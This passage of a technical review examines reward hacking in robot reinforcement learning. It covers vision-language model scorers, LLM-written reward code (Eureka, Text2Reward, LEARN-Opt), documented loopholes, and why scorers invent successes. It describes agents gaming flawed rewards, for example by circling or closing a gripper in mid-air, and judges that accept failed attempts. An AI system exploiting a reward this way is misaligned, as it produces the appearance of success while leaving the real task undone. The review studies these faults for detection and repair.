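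The researchers gave the general-purpose models fewer images because this worked better. On ten simple Meta-World tasks, they tried several combinations of cameras and timesteps with GPT-5 and Gemini. Agents succeeded most often when the models saw only the external camera's images from the current and previous timesteps. Adding the first timestep didn't help and sometimes hurt, perhaps because the extra images distracted from the relevant change. The researchers also told Gemini, but not GPT-5, to estimate conservatively when progress was uncertain, and agents still exploited Gemini. These results make it less likely that a shortage of images explains the exploits. But the test compared success rates, not exploits, so an extra frame could have turned some exploits into signal-limited failures without changing the success rate.

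### Comparisons that change the number of frames

An older experiment comes closer to varying only the frames. *PixL2R* (2020) trained a network to score how well a robot's behaviour matched a written instruction. When the network was trained and used with only the last frame of the behaviour so far, robots learned about as efficiently as they did with the whole sequence. When it received all the frames but averaged their features, which discards their order, the score no longer gave a significant benefit, so combining frames poorly was worse than using one frame. However, the robots also received a detailed hand-written reward throughout, which would have discouraged them from exploiting the learned score, so the experiment provides very little evidence about exploits.

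Several studies have compared scorers given different numbers of frames from recorded attempts, without training an agent on the scores. In *WorldGym* (2025), GPT-4o judged success significantly less accurately from the first and last frames than from the entire video. This result comes from an earlier version of the work that used a different prompt, so the prompt's wording may account for part of the difference.

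Chen gives more exact figures for RoboJev, on 459 attempts from laboratories and robots outside its robot-specific training data. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect scorer gets 1. RoboJev reached 0.776 with only the final frame from each camera and 0.890 with ten frames from the main camera plus the final frames from any others. The same model produced both results, though more of its training used ten frames. For JEV-27B-VL, which Chen adapted to make RoboJev, going from four frames to ten raised AUROC only from 0.880 to 0.900, and the prompt also changed. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the first few extra frames.

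More video can also make a scorer less accurate. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (2026) compared two models with the same training set-up, one that received the whole video and one that received a short snippet and its own earlier reasoning. As videos got longer, the whole-video model fell further behind in accuracy and took longer to respond, while the snippet model's response time stayed constant. SOLE-R1 similarly uses a few frames and a previous estimate, which may be a better design than adding frames.

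These comparisons support using more than one frame to judge recorded attempts. They don't show that agents exploit such a scorer less, because an agent in training can produce attempts unlike the recorded ones. The scorer in *VLAW* was overly generous even though it received 16 frames per attempt. A direct test would train two groups of agents with the same scorer and prompt, give the scorer one frame for the first group and ten for the second, and plot perceived against true success for both. No published experiment seems to have done this.

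### Have larger models solved the problem?

In 2023, the CLIP experiments on humanoids gave good reason to expect larger models to be harder to exploit, because the largest model worked best. If exploits come from errors of perception, a model that makes fewer errors should have fewer exploits.

The SOLE-R1 results count against the strong version of the claim that larger scorers are harder to exploit. Agents exploited GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, both from 2025, more than SOLE-R1, although Schroeder and colleagues say both are much larger. Size may still help, since GPT-5 taught robots seven tasks, while the researchers left out open models such as a 72-billion-parameter Qwen because those achieved no meaningful success. Robots also learned more of the 40 tasks when the team added more types of task to SOLE-R1's training videos and kept the model and the amount of training the same. The team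 reports these results only as success rates, so they don't show whether exploits became rarer.

Navasardyan and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of model size on its own. They tested three sizes of the same Qwen model on their recorded robot attempts. The models received video clips, or 32 frames if they couldn't process video. The table also includes the two best models in the study.

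| Model | Balanced accuracy, average over sources | Balanced accuracy on assembly tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking, 2 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking, 4 billion | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking, 8 billion | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Larger Qwen models were clearly better on average, but on assembly tasks all three were close to guessing. There were only 124 assembly recordings, so the drop at 8 billion parameters is probably noise. A developer who chose a larger model for its better average could still get a scorer that is no harder to exploit on a task that depends on contact. A larger Qwen model was no better in the Demo2Reward experiments either.

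Robot-specific training does not reliably make up for a model's small size either. Navasardyan and colleagues could compare five specialized models with the general models they were built from, and all five had become worse at judging these attempts. Chen found a trade-off in a 4-billion-parameter version of RoboJev, where he could adjust how strongly the robot-specific training affected the model. Raising the strength from a quarter to full increased AUROC from 0.950 to 0.978 on the robot arm it had trained on, but lowered it from 0.820 to 0.750 on unfamiliar robots and laboratories. SOLE-R1 also owes its performance to specialized training. It did well on robots it had not trained on, but these results are a reason to check it on new ones.

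Chen also tested general models from 2026. The first column of results is for the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm, and the second is for the 459 attempts with other robots or in other laboratories.

| Model | Frames from main camera | SO-101 arm, balanced accuracy | Other settings, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
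| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 92.5% | 74.4% |
| JEV-27B-VL | 4 | 87.7% | 77.4% |
| JEV-27B-VL | 10 | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| RoboJev-27B | 10 | 95.2% | 78.2% |

The newest general models made few mistakes with the SO-101, but in the other settings they were wrong about a fifth to a quarter of the time. An open model with 27 billion parameters did about as well in those settings from the same four frames. More frames might help the commercial models, but Chen didn't test this. Some apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. The recordings come from the Robometer project. Navasardyan and colleagues used data from the same project and found no documentation of how anyone had verified its labels.

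Balanced accuracy also combines false positives with missed successes, and agents can exploit only the false positives. A model that scores 79 percent could be hard to exploit but often fail to reward real successes, or it could accept many failures and be easy to exploit. Chen built a way to use RoboJev's verdict as a reward at the end of an episode, but he has not yet measured what agents learn from it, and he warns that they could exploit its errors. There appear to be no published results from agents trained on scores from the 2026 models in his table.

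## What loopholes appear in reward code written by language models?

Unlike the scorers discussed so far, reward code usually receives exact values from the simulator, such as the position of a drawer handle in metres, so a misleading camera view doesn't affect it. But the code may still measure the wrong quantity and so reward the wrong behaviour.

The function below is an illustration, not the output of a real system. It is meant to reward a robot arm for pulling a drawer open by 30 centimetres. The variable `outward` is the direction the drawer slides.

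```python
def reward(gripper, shut_handle, outward, fingers_closed):
    goal = shut_handle + 0.30 * outward   # where the handle should end up
    gap = dist(gripper, goal)
    r = -gap                              # bring the gripper to the goal
    if gap < 0.02 and fingers_closed:
        r += 1.0                          # drawer open
    return r
```

The code doesn't check whether the gripper is holding the handle. An arm gets the highest reward by closing its fingers in the air 30 centimetres in front of the shut drawer and staying there. Opening the drawer gives the same reward per step but takes longer. Suppose the arm starts half a metre from the drawer and moves 2 centimetres per step, in an episode of 100 steps. It collects the bonus on 91 steps if it goes straight to that point and on 61 if it first goes to the handle and pulls it there, so a perfect learning algorithm would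 learn to leave the drawer shut.

The correction is to measure where the handle is now:

```python
    gap = dist(handle, goal)              # how far the drawer still has to move
    r = -gap - 0.1 * dist(gripper, handle)
    if gap < 0.02:
        r += 1.0
```

The small second term guides the arm to the handle, because `gap` doesn't change until the arm moves the drawer.

A reader can find this mistake in the definition of `gap`, and a developer can test for it by placing the gripper at the goal with the drawer shut and printing the reward. In the FuRL experiments in section 2, a gripper ended up in much the same position relative to a door, but its reward was a similarity score, so there was no faulty line of code to find.

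### How Eureka chooses a reward

The best-known system for writing reward code is Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, tested on 29 simulated robot tasks. It searches for a good reward as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's source code that define the state and the actions. If the simulator already has a reward, the system leaves that code out.
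2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions. Each returns a total and the separate values of its components, such as one for distance and one for rotation.
3. The system trains an agent on each candidate that runs without errors.
4. A task metric $F$ measures how well each trained agent does the task, and the candidate with the highest value wins the round.
5. GPT-4 receives the winning code, along with the values of its components and of $F$ at several points during training, and writes 16 modified versions.

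The researchers ran five searches per task, each lasting five rounds. The resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83 percent of the tasks. When GPT-4 received only the values of $F$, without feedback on components, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 percent. Logs of components can also help people notice an exploit, as a later section explains.

The metric $F$ is the main protection against loopholes. People wrote it as part of the benchmark, and for the 20 tasks with a pair of robot hands it records whether the task was done. The amount of reward an agent collected does not affect which reward function the search selects. If GPT-4 wrote the drawer function above, the trained agent would earn close to the maximum reward, but $F$ would be zero, and the search would rank any candidate that opened the drawer even occasionally above it.

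Selection by $F$ doesn't remove mistakes that do little harm to the result. Ma and colleagues publish one function to illustrate how the search improves a reward. It is for turning an object in a robot hand, and its last addition is a penalty for spinning the object too fast. With $\omega$ for the speed of rotation, the penalty is

$$\text{penalty}(\omega)=\begin{cases}e^{-5(\omega-0.5)} & \text{if } \omega>0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

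The exponent has the wrong sign for this purpose. The penalty is almost 1 just above the threshold but falls to 0.08 at a speed of 1 and 0.0006 at a speed of 2, so an object that spins very fast incurs almost no penalty. It is unknown whether any agent exploited this, and the effect may have been small because the penalty has a weight of only 0.2.

The published results could also miss exploits that appear late in training, as with RoboCLIP in section 5, because the researchers took ten saved versions of the agent from each training run and counted only the one with the highest $F$.

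The metric can also be incomplete. In one experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and, instead of using a metric, described in words what GPT-4 should improve. The resulting agent ran a little slower than the one from the ordinary search, but a large majority of 20 people who compared videos preferred it, and the researchers describe its gait as safer and more stable.

### What can catch a loophole when there is no metric?

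One remedy is to have people watch the agent. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which also uses GPT-4 to write reward code, does this. After each training run, a user sees a video of the agent and its learning curve, but not the code, and says in plain language what is wrong. GPT-4 then rewrites the reward. When the task was to stack one cube on another, two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100 percent if GPT-4 had started from an example of expert-written code for another task. The improvement was smaller without the example.

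The system also runs each new function and returns any error messages to GPT-4, which reduced the share of faulty functions from 10 percent to almost none. This check finds code that crashes, but the drawer function runs without errors, so its fault would be visible only in the video.

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, argue that Eureka automates the improvement of rewards but can't define good performance. Their system, LEARN-Opt, is meant to replace both human judgment and a predefined metric. A language model reads a description of the robot and the task, proposes a way to measure success, and writes code that computes this measure from recordings of the trained agents. The system repeats this three times and selects the best reward by a vote among the three resulting programs.

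The researchers compared this with Eureka and with a version of LEARN-Opt that used human-written metrics. The table gives the average over ten searches, each evaluated with the random seed used during that search.

| Task and measure | Eureka | LEARN-Opt, own metrics | LEARN-Opt, human metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Four-legged robot: forward speed | 5.28 | 6.27 | 8.12 |
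| Humanoid: forward speed | 4.14 | 4.93 | 5.33 |
| Cabinet: share of time with the drawer open | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Human metrics helped most with the quadcopter and the four-legged robot, largely by preventing bad searches. For the four-legged robot, the standard deviation between searches fell from 2.40 to 0.42. Human metrics made little difference for the cabinet, and in a fifth task, balancing a pole, the average result on new seeds was slightly worse with them. Eureka's near-zero result on the cabinet is little evidence about the effect of metrics, since Eureka had one. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute that result to source code that gave the model too little information about the task.

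The LEARN-Opt paper mainly claims that its system matches or beats Eureka without a human metric. This is true of the best of ten searches, but that search was identified using the human metrics. Someone without a metric would have ten rewards and no independent way to choose between them. With either system, the average search produced a reward that did worse than the simulator's default.

A metric written separately from the reward could catch some loopholes, because a mistake in one program may not appear in the other, and voting filters out occasional mistakes. But all the programs come from the same description and, in the main experiments, the same model. If the model assumes that a gripper 30 centimetres in front of the drawer must have pulled it open, the reward and all three metrics could contain the same mistake. The published results measure performance, so they don't show which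 of the weak searches failed because an agent exploited its reward.

### Which loopholes have researchers documented?

Two other studies describe faulty reward code in more detail. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied why such code fails and tried to repair it. In *Code as Reward*, Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) tested reward programs before training any agent on them. The table combines cases from both studies with one from *Text2Reward*. "Key-and-door task" refers to DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

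| What the code rewarded | What happened | How people noticed | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 for every step forward, in the key-and-door task | The agent walked in circles and succeeded in about 5% of episodes | High reward with low success | Observed exploit (Wang and colleagues) |
| 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, in the same task | The agent succeeded in 29% of episodes in a short trial | Trial results and reading the code | Observed fault, presumed exploit (Wang and colleagues) |
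| Lying down, for a four-legged robot | The robot lay in an orientation the user did not want | The user watched a video | Observed, but the instruction was ambiguous (Xie and colleagues) |
| Being close to the key, in place of picking it up | Random movement earned the reward in 43% of attempts | A test before training | Observed fault, no agent trained on it (Venuto and colleagues) |
| Blue blocks inside a yellow square, with all the blocks treated as one shape | Random movement earned the reward in over 10% of attempts | The same test | Observed fault, no agent trained on it (Venuto and colleagues) |
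| Red blocks in bowls, with only one of the blocks detected | Nothing, since this never occurred | The researchers thought of it | Speculation (Venuto and colleagues) |

Only the walking agent clearly exploits its reward in the sense defined in section 1, and the evidence for that case is just one generated function and a short description.

The robot that lay down the wrong way up fails the test from section 1, because a careful person given only the instruction to lie down might have accepted either orientation. The instruction was inadequate, not the code. Reward code can also fail to help an agent learn. Xie and colleagues found that one function for opening a door omitted the door's movement, which slowed learning. Despite its resemblance to the drawer example, this failure was probably signal-limited, because they describe an agent that struggled to learn rather than one that found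 another way to score.

We shouldn't conclude from this short list that loopholes are rare. A search like Eureka's automatically discards a candidate with a low $F$, without anyone having to find out what its agent was doing.

### Rewriting a reward after a short trial

Wang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, write reward code for 13 environments. Nine were grid worlds from MiniGrid, a collection of puzzles with keys, doors and rooms. In the other four, a simulated robot had to reach a point or move forward. The code could read information such as the agent's position and what it was carrying. It could also store what had already happened in an episode, so that a bonus for the key, for example, could apply only once.

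The researchers examined the functions that failed and sorted them into three classes:

- In reward flooding, small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. The walking agent is the clearest example. Fifty steps forward earned it 1.0, as much as it could get from the environment for reaching the goal.
- In a semantic or interface error, the model misunderstands the environment. MiniGrid's action 0, for instance, means "turn left", but the model sometimes treated action numbers as directions of travel.
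- In weak shaping, the bonuses are too small to guide the agent. This was rarer and harder to tell apart from ordinary difficulties with learning.

Flooding is the class most likely to produce an exploit. It often gives the agent an incentive to prolong an episode instead of finishing it.

To repair a grid-world reward, the researchers trained an agent on it for 500 episodes and applied simple rules to the results. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20 percent, the system warned the model of possible reward hacking. If the average reward was below 0.1 and the success rate was below 10 percent, it warned that the bonuses were too weak. A third rule, for stalled learning, required more than 1,000 episodes, so it never applied. The model then received its old code, the results and the warning, and wrote a new version. This process repeated until the success rate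 reached 95 percent, up to a maximum of three times. A new agent then trained on the final version for 3,000 episodes.

In the run that began with a bonus for holding the key, the first version of the reward code gave 0.25 for opening the door, and an agent could get the same amount by holding the key for 25 steps. Three rewrites removed the repeated key bonus, raised the door bonus to 0.3 and added a penalty for standing still too long. The success rate in the trials rose from 29 to 67 to 78 percent, and the agent trained on the final version reached 99 percent.

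The next table gives average success rates over ten seeds in six of the grid worlds.

| Environment | No added reward | First version of the code | After rewriting | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
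| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

The large gains in the first two rows overstate what the diagnosis contributed, because the prompt for rewriting also included a list of common mistakes that the first prompt lacked, including a warning against rewards at every step. When the model received only the trial results, success was 68.6 percent on DoorKey and 11.5 percent on KeyCorridor. Adding the list raised this to 87.6 and 70.7 percent. The diagnosis accounted for the rest of the gain, which could be due to chance.

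A stricter comparison included the warnings and a full description of the interface from the start. Two stronger models also took part.

| Model | DoorKey, before → after rewriting | KeyCorridor, before → after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% → 94.6% | 52.1% → 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% → 99.9% | 84.2% → 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% → 99.6% | 62.7% → 77.9% |

None of these six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The interface errors that an automatic check could find disappeared. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the model in advance which mistakes to avoid, which takes almost no extra effort. Picking the best of three independent functions after short trials also worked well, giving 92.3 percent on DoorKey and 60.1 percent on KeyCorridor without any rewriting.

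The rule for detecting reward hacking raised false alarms. Early in training, an agent may collect bonuses for the key and the door before it can reach the goal, and its results then look like those of an agent exploiting the reward. In a small test with three seeds, switching the rule off raised success on KeyCorridor from 71 to 100 percent. The rule did worse with the running and hopping robots. Those environments have no test for success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero while rewards were around 2,000. The model received a warning of reward hacking in every round and removed parts of the reward that had been working.

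The rule compares reward with true success, so it needs a success signal, just as Eureka does. For the running and hopping robots, Wang and colleagues replaced this rule with one that checks whether reward is falling or has stopped rising. That ended the false alarms, but a rule based on reward alone can't detect an exploit, because reward also rises when an agent exploits its scorer.

On DoorKey, bad reward functions failed consistently. The success rates of agents trained on the same function with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 47.5 points between functions. One or two training runs may therefore be enough to identify a bad function for a task like this. On KeyCorridor and the robot tasks, differences between functions accounted for much less of the variation.

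### Testing a program before training on it

Venuto and colleagues look for faults in reward programs before training any agent. Reward code usually reads exact state, but their programs take an image and find objects in it by colour and shape. GPT-4 receives one image of the start and one of the completed task, infers the goal, divides it into smaller tasks and writes a program to check each of them. For example, one program counts a door as open when the door's outline changes from roughly a square to a narrower rectangle.

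Each program must then report success in both of two recordings of an expert and in fewer than 10 of 100 recordings of an agent that moves at random. If it fails either test, GPT-4 tries again. The first program for detecting that the agent had picked up the key measured the agent's distance from it, and random movement satisfied this check in 43 percent of attempts. The accepted version checks whether the key has disappeared from the image. GPT-4 often needed several tries, and a program that had to locate an M-shaped block failed 11 times.

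The programs that pass give the agent a partial reward for each smaller task, in order. Agents trained with these rewards learned the 8×8 DoorKey task, which the same algorithm did not learn from the final reward alone.

The tests catch loopholes that an agent could find by chance, but a trained agent can find much rarer ones. A false positive that occurs in 5 percent of random attempts passes the tests, yet an agent might learn to produce it every time. One that occurs in one random attempt in a thousand has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing at all in 100 recordings. The hallucination trick in NetHack would almost certainly have passed because it required an agent to survive for thousands of turns.

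The bonus in the drawer function would probably pass as well. An expert who pulls the drawer open finishes with the gripper closed at the goal, and a randomly moving arm will rarely have its gripper closed within 2 centimetres of that point. The test could miss the error in the speculative case of the undetected red blocks for the same reason, since an expert puts every block in a bowl, including the one the program can see. Venuto and colleagues suggest also requiring that the program report success only near the end of the expert's recording. This would help with the blocks, since the visible one may reach its bowl early, but not with the drawer, where the gripper reaches the goal just as the drawer opens. A recording of a failed attempt would be more useful for the drawer, because if the gripper slips off the handle and the arm finishes the pulling motion anyway, the program reports success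 while the drawer is still shut.

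## Why do vision-language models misjudge progress on a task?

To explain a wrong score from a vision-language model, researchers have to look at how the model learned and test it on recordings for which they know the right answer. They can't find the cause by reading its code, as they could with reward code. Good evidence now supports some of their explanations, but others are still guesses.

### What a contrastive model learns from captions

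CLIP processes its training images and captions in large batches. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$ in a batch of $N$ pairs. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal L=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

plus the same expression with images and captions swapped. The small constant $\tau$ magnifies differences between similarities. The loss is low when each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch.

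Most of those other captions describe something unrelated. In an invented example, a photograph of a lid on a pot has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.15 with each of 1,000 captions about dogs, beaches and cars. If $\tau$ is 0.01, the fraction in the formula is already 0.9997, so training can hardly increase it. To reach this value, the model only has to detect a pot and a lid. It would need to detect whether the lid is on the pot, beside it or 2 centimetres above it only if the batch contained captions that differed in the lid's position.

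Captions that distinguish degrees of completion are probably rare, because a caption usually just names a scene. "A person opening a door" could describe a door that is barely ajar or nearly wide open. The training loss also does little to teach the model word order. "A lid on a pot" and "a pot on a lid" contain the same words, and confusing them barely increases the loss unless both appear in the same batch.

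We would therefore expect two kinds of error. Scores could change little from one stage of a task to the next, and they could be high for any image with the right objects in it, such as one of a gripper beside a door that is still closed. But this expectation is based only on what the training requires, and a model may learn more than that.

Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, plotted a contrastive score for the text "Open a door with a revolving joint" during an expert's attempt to open a door in Meta-World. Ideally, the score would rise until the door was open. It reflected some of the progress, but it was noisy and often didn't match what the images showed. The score came from LIV, the contrastive model used in the FuRL experiments. Unlike plain CLIP, LIV had received extra training on videos of people so that its scores would track progress.

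One curve is little evidence, but LIV also did poorly in a much larger test. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) tested LIV on 20 recordings from each of 50 robot datasets, most of them demonstrations by people. They measured the rank correlation between the scores and the order of the frames, which is 1 if each frame scores higher than the one before, around 0 if there is no relation, and −1 if each frame scores lower. When the goal was a written instruction, LIV's scores were no better than random.

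For datasets without instructions, the goal was the last frame of the recording, and LIV did nearly as well as the best method compared. Ma and colleagues point out that this is easier, since later frames tend to look more like the last one. The two results come from different datasets, so they aren't strictly comparable, though they suggest that LIV can measure how similar two images are but has trouble connecting the stages of a task to a sentence.

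### Are simulated images the problem?

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the noisy scores to a gap between the model's training data and the environment it scores. Simulated scenes don't look like web photographs, and more realistic colours helped a CLIP-scored humanoid learn to kneel. However, Ghosh and colleagues did not test the same task with more realistic images. The recordings in the larger test showed real robots, and LIV still failed with written goals, so unrealistic rendering can't be the whole explanation.

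Their remedy was to adapt LIV to the environment with small trainable layers on top of the frozen model, as in FuRL. The layers learned partly from people's choices between pairs of short segments, and partly by predicting which action $a_t$ had led from one image to the next:

$$\lVert f(\mathbf z_t,\mathbf z_{t+1})-a_t\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbf z_t$ is the adapted embedding of the image at step $t$, and $f$ is a linear layer. Predicting the action requires the embedding to capture the small changes that one movement of the arm makes, which training on captions does little to encourage.

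Averaged over five expert attempts at opening a door and five at closing a drawer, the adapted scores were higher near the end and no longer dropped abruptly. Agents trained with this method on 1,000 human choices did as well as agents trained with an established method on 2,000. Agents that relied on LIV alone had no meaningful success. Without the action-prediction term, agents improved at first and then got worse. The researchers think this happened because people had judged the behaviour of an earlier, less skilled policy, and the scores didn't generalize to what the agent did later.

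### Do generative scorers lean towards "yes"?

*VLAW* uses the probability threshold from section 1 because it found direct answers from Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, overly optimistic. It compared the direct answers with this stricter rule on 40 robot attempts labelled by hand.

| | Direct answer: accepted | Direct answer: rejected | Stricter rule: accepted | Stricter rule: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
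| 22 successful attempts | 15 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| 18 failed attempts | 8 | 10 | 2 | 16 |

The stricter rule cut false positives from 44 to 11 percent of failed attempts. But it also raised missed successes from 32 to 55 percent of successful attempts, so the number of correct verdicts rose only from 25 to 26.

"Overly optimistic" only partly describes the model, which accepted 23 attempts when 22 had succeeded overall. Its bigger problem was that it accepted some failed attempts and rejected some successful ones. The stricter rule removed 11 acceptances, including six false positives. Removing 11 at random would have removed about four false positives, so the probabilities may contain some useful information, but with so few attempts the difference could also be luck.

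Accepting more missed successes in return for fewer false positives made sense for *VLAW*, which generates 500 artificial videos of attempts per task and trains the robot to imitate those that the scorer accepts. Missing a success removes only one of many usable videos, which does less harm than giving the robot a bad example to copy. Losing half of its rewards would do more harm to an agent that learns by trial and error and rarely succeeds.

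Ma and colleagues had similar trouble with direct questions about simulated two-armed robots. The model caught 73 percent of the successes, but only about a third of the attempts it accepted had really succeeded. When it reasoned in writing before answering, this share rose to 44 percent. (They interpret the low share as a bias towards answering "failure", but a model with that bias would accept too few attempts, not too many.)

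Some vision-language models are more likely to miss a real event than to report a false one, so a developer can't assume that a new scorer will give too much credit. *VESSI* (2026) tested vision-language models on surveillance footage of crimes, comparing their answers with human labels for 5,909 frames under three wordings of the question. Qwen2.5-VL gave a false alarm in only 6 percent of cases where there was nothing to report, but it missed about 75 percent of the cases it should have flagged. Other models raised more false alarms, and the wording also affected the results.

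The share of errors that are false positives can also be misleading. *OSReward* (2026), a study of models that judge whether a program has completed a task on a computer, reports that 88 percent of the judges' errors on one benchmark were false positives. But if most of the attempts failed, most of an unbiased judge's errors would also be false positives.

The false-positive rate avoids this problem because it counts only failed attempts. In the same study, it rose from 20 to 37 percent when a task took more than 16 steps. *OSReward* attributes this to the judges receiving only the last five screenshots, which can't show that everything before them was done. This is plausible, but varying the number of screenshots from one to 16 made no consistent difference to the judges' overall accuracy. The earlier screenshots may matter only for long tasks, or the judges may not make good use of them.

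### How far off are the best models?

*RoboReward* tested 22 models on 2,831 recordings of real robots. Each model had to score the end of an attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (fully done). Collecting the failures was the hard part, because most public robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. The researchers used three sources:

- They kept the video of a successful attempt and changed the instruction. A robot that puts a pepper into a pot has made partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf" and none on "clean the pot on the stove".
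- They cut successful videos short and kept the original instruction.
- They added RoboArena, a collection of real attempts by robot policies in which people had already scored both successes and failures.

A vision-language model filtered the altered examples, and a person then checked every recording in the test set and discarded those whose score didn't fit. The table gives the average distance between a model's score and the correct score. If all five scores were equally common, a scorer that always answered 3 would be off by 1.2 on average.

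| Model | Error on all sources | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.61 | 1.44 |

Newer models were not always better. Among these 2025 models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both did worse than GPT-5. Results also depended heavily on where the recordings came from. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one dataset and 1.37 on another, so its average error is a poor predictor of how it would do in a particular kitchen.

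GPT-5 mini may have placed second partly because of how the researchers built the test. The people checking the labels also saw GPT-5 mini's reasons for accepting them, which could have biased the labels they kept towards its judgement. This bias is unlikely to explain its whole lead, because GPT-5 mini also beat GPT-5 on RoboArena, where the original scores came from people.

The top model, RoboReward 8B, is Qwen3-VL 8B trained further on about 45,000 examples from the same sources. The training lowered its error by 0.23 overall but only by 0.08 on RoboArena, so most of the improvement was on recordings with altered instructions or early endings, which resemble its training examples. Real robot failures seem harder to learn to judge.

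### Events that never happened

Average errors don't show why a model misjudges an attempt. To find out, *RoboReward* asked Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 to describe in detail each video of three attempts it had misjudged, including the two from section 1.

| What happened | Score | What the description reported |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper slid off to one side and the drawer stayed shut | 5 of 5 | The fingers closed around the handle and the arm dragged the box |
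| The robot pulled the drawer open | 2 of 5 | The gripper stopped in front of the handle, ready to grasp it |
| The robot held a toy monkey above a towel | 5 of 5 | The gripper lowered the monkey and placed it on the towel |

All three descriptions identify the objects correctly, even the label on a can in the background. The two false positives add the event that would normally come next. The researchers suggest that when the images show only part of what happened, the model fills in what typically happens with a robot and a drawer. General-purpose models in the SOLE-R1 experiments also often reported a success that the images contradicted.

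This explanation is attractive but not well tested. The researchers chose the three cases as examples, and the model gave its descriptions in response to a separate question, so it may not have relied on the same invented events when it gave its scores. The second case needs a different explanation, since the usual story would have ended with an open drawer. If the model received only about one frame per second, the pull may have happened between frames or after the last one.

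The videos that *RoboReward* cut short could better test whether models fill in a task's usual ending. A model that does this should give high scores to attempts that stop just before the goal, and more often for familiar tasks than for unfamiliar ones. The published results are broken down by dataset but not by type of failure, so they don't show whether this happens.

Invented events also tend to involve details that are hard to see. A gripper closed on a handle may look only a few pixels different from one closed next to it, and the gap between a toy and a towel may be just as small. The reaching experiment with Gemma showed directly that a scorer can misjudge distance along the camera's line of sight. The evidence that models misjudge contact is mostly examples like these and errors that people sorted by hand. A model with poor visual evidence and a strong expectation will probably follow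 the expectation, so it is hard to tell which of the two caused an error.

### Did fewer scoring errors help a real robot?

The researchers then used the scores to train a real robot arm on the two tasks from the examples. The arm's initial policy could attempt many tasks but seldom succeeded at these two. They trained it separately with rewards from a person, RoboReward 8B and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, given at the end of each attempt, and tested each resulting policy in 20 trials.

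| Source of the reward | Moved the monkey onto the towel | Pulled the drawer open |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The more accurate scorer produced the better robot on both tasks. On the monkey task, the robot trained with rewards from RoboReward 8B succeeded ten times and the one trained with rewards from Gemini succeeded twice, a difference that chance variation between trials is unlikely to explain. But the results seem to come from one training run per reward, and another run might have gone differently. The person also gave scores of 1 or 0 while the models gave scores from 1 to 5, so the format could explain part of the gap between person and model.

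In simulated experiments, agents also tended to be more successful when the scorer used to train them was more accurate on recordings. The correlation was 0.83 across three tasks and several versions of a scorer. The real-robot results don't include the rewards the robots collected, so we can't tell whether the robot trained on Gemini's scores learned to hold the monkey over the towel or whether the scores were too erratic to teach it anything.

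### When a later frame means more progress

Labelling every frame of a robot video by hand is slow, so researchers often use elapsed time as a substitute, as with SOLE-R1's real videos. In a successful attempt with $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets a progress label of $t/T$. This is reasonable as long as every video shows an expert heading steadily towards the goal. A model trained to minimize squared error on these labels learns to predict the average label of whatever resembles its input $x$:

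$$v(x)=\mathbb E\left[\frac tT\;\middle|\;x\right]$$

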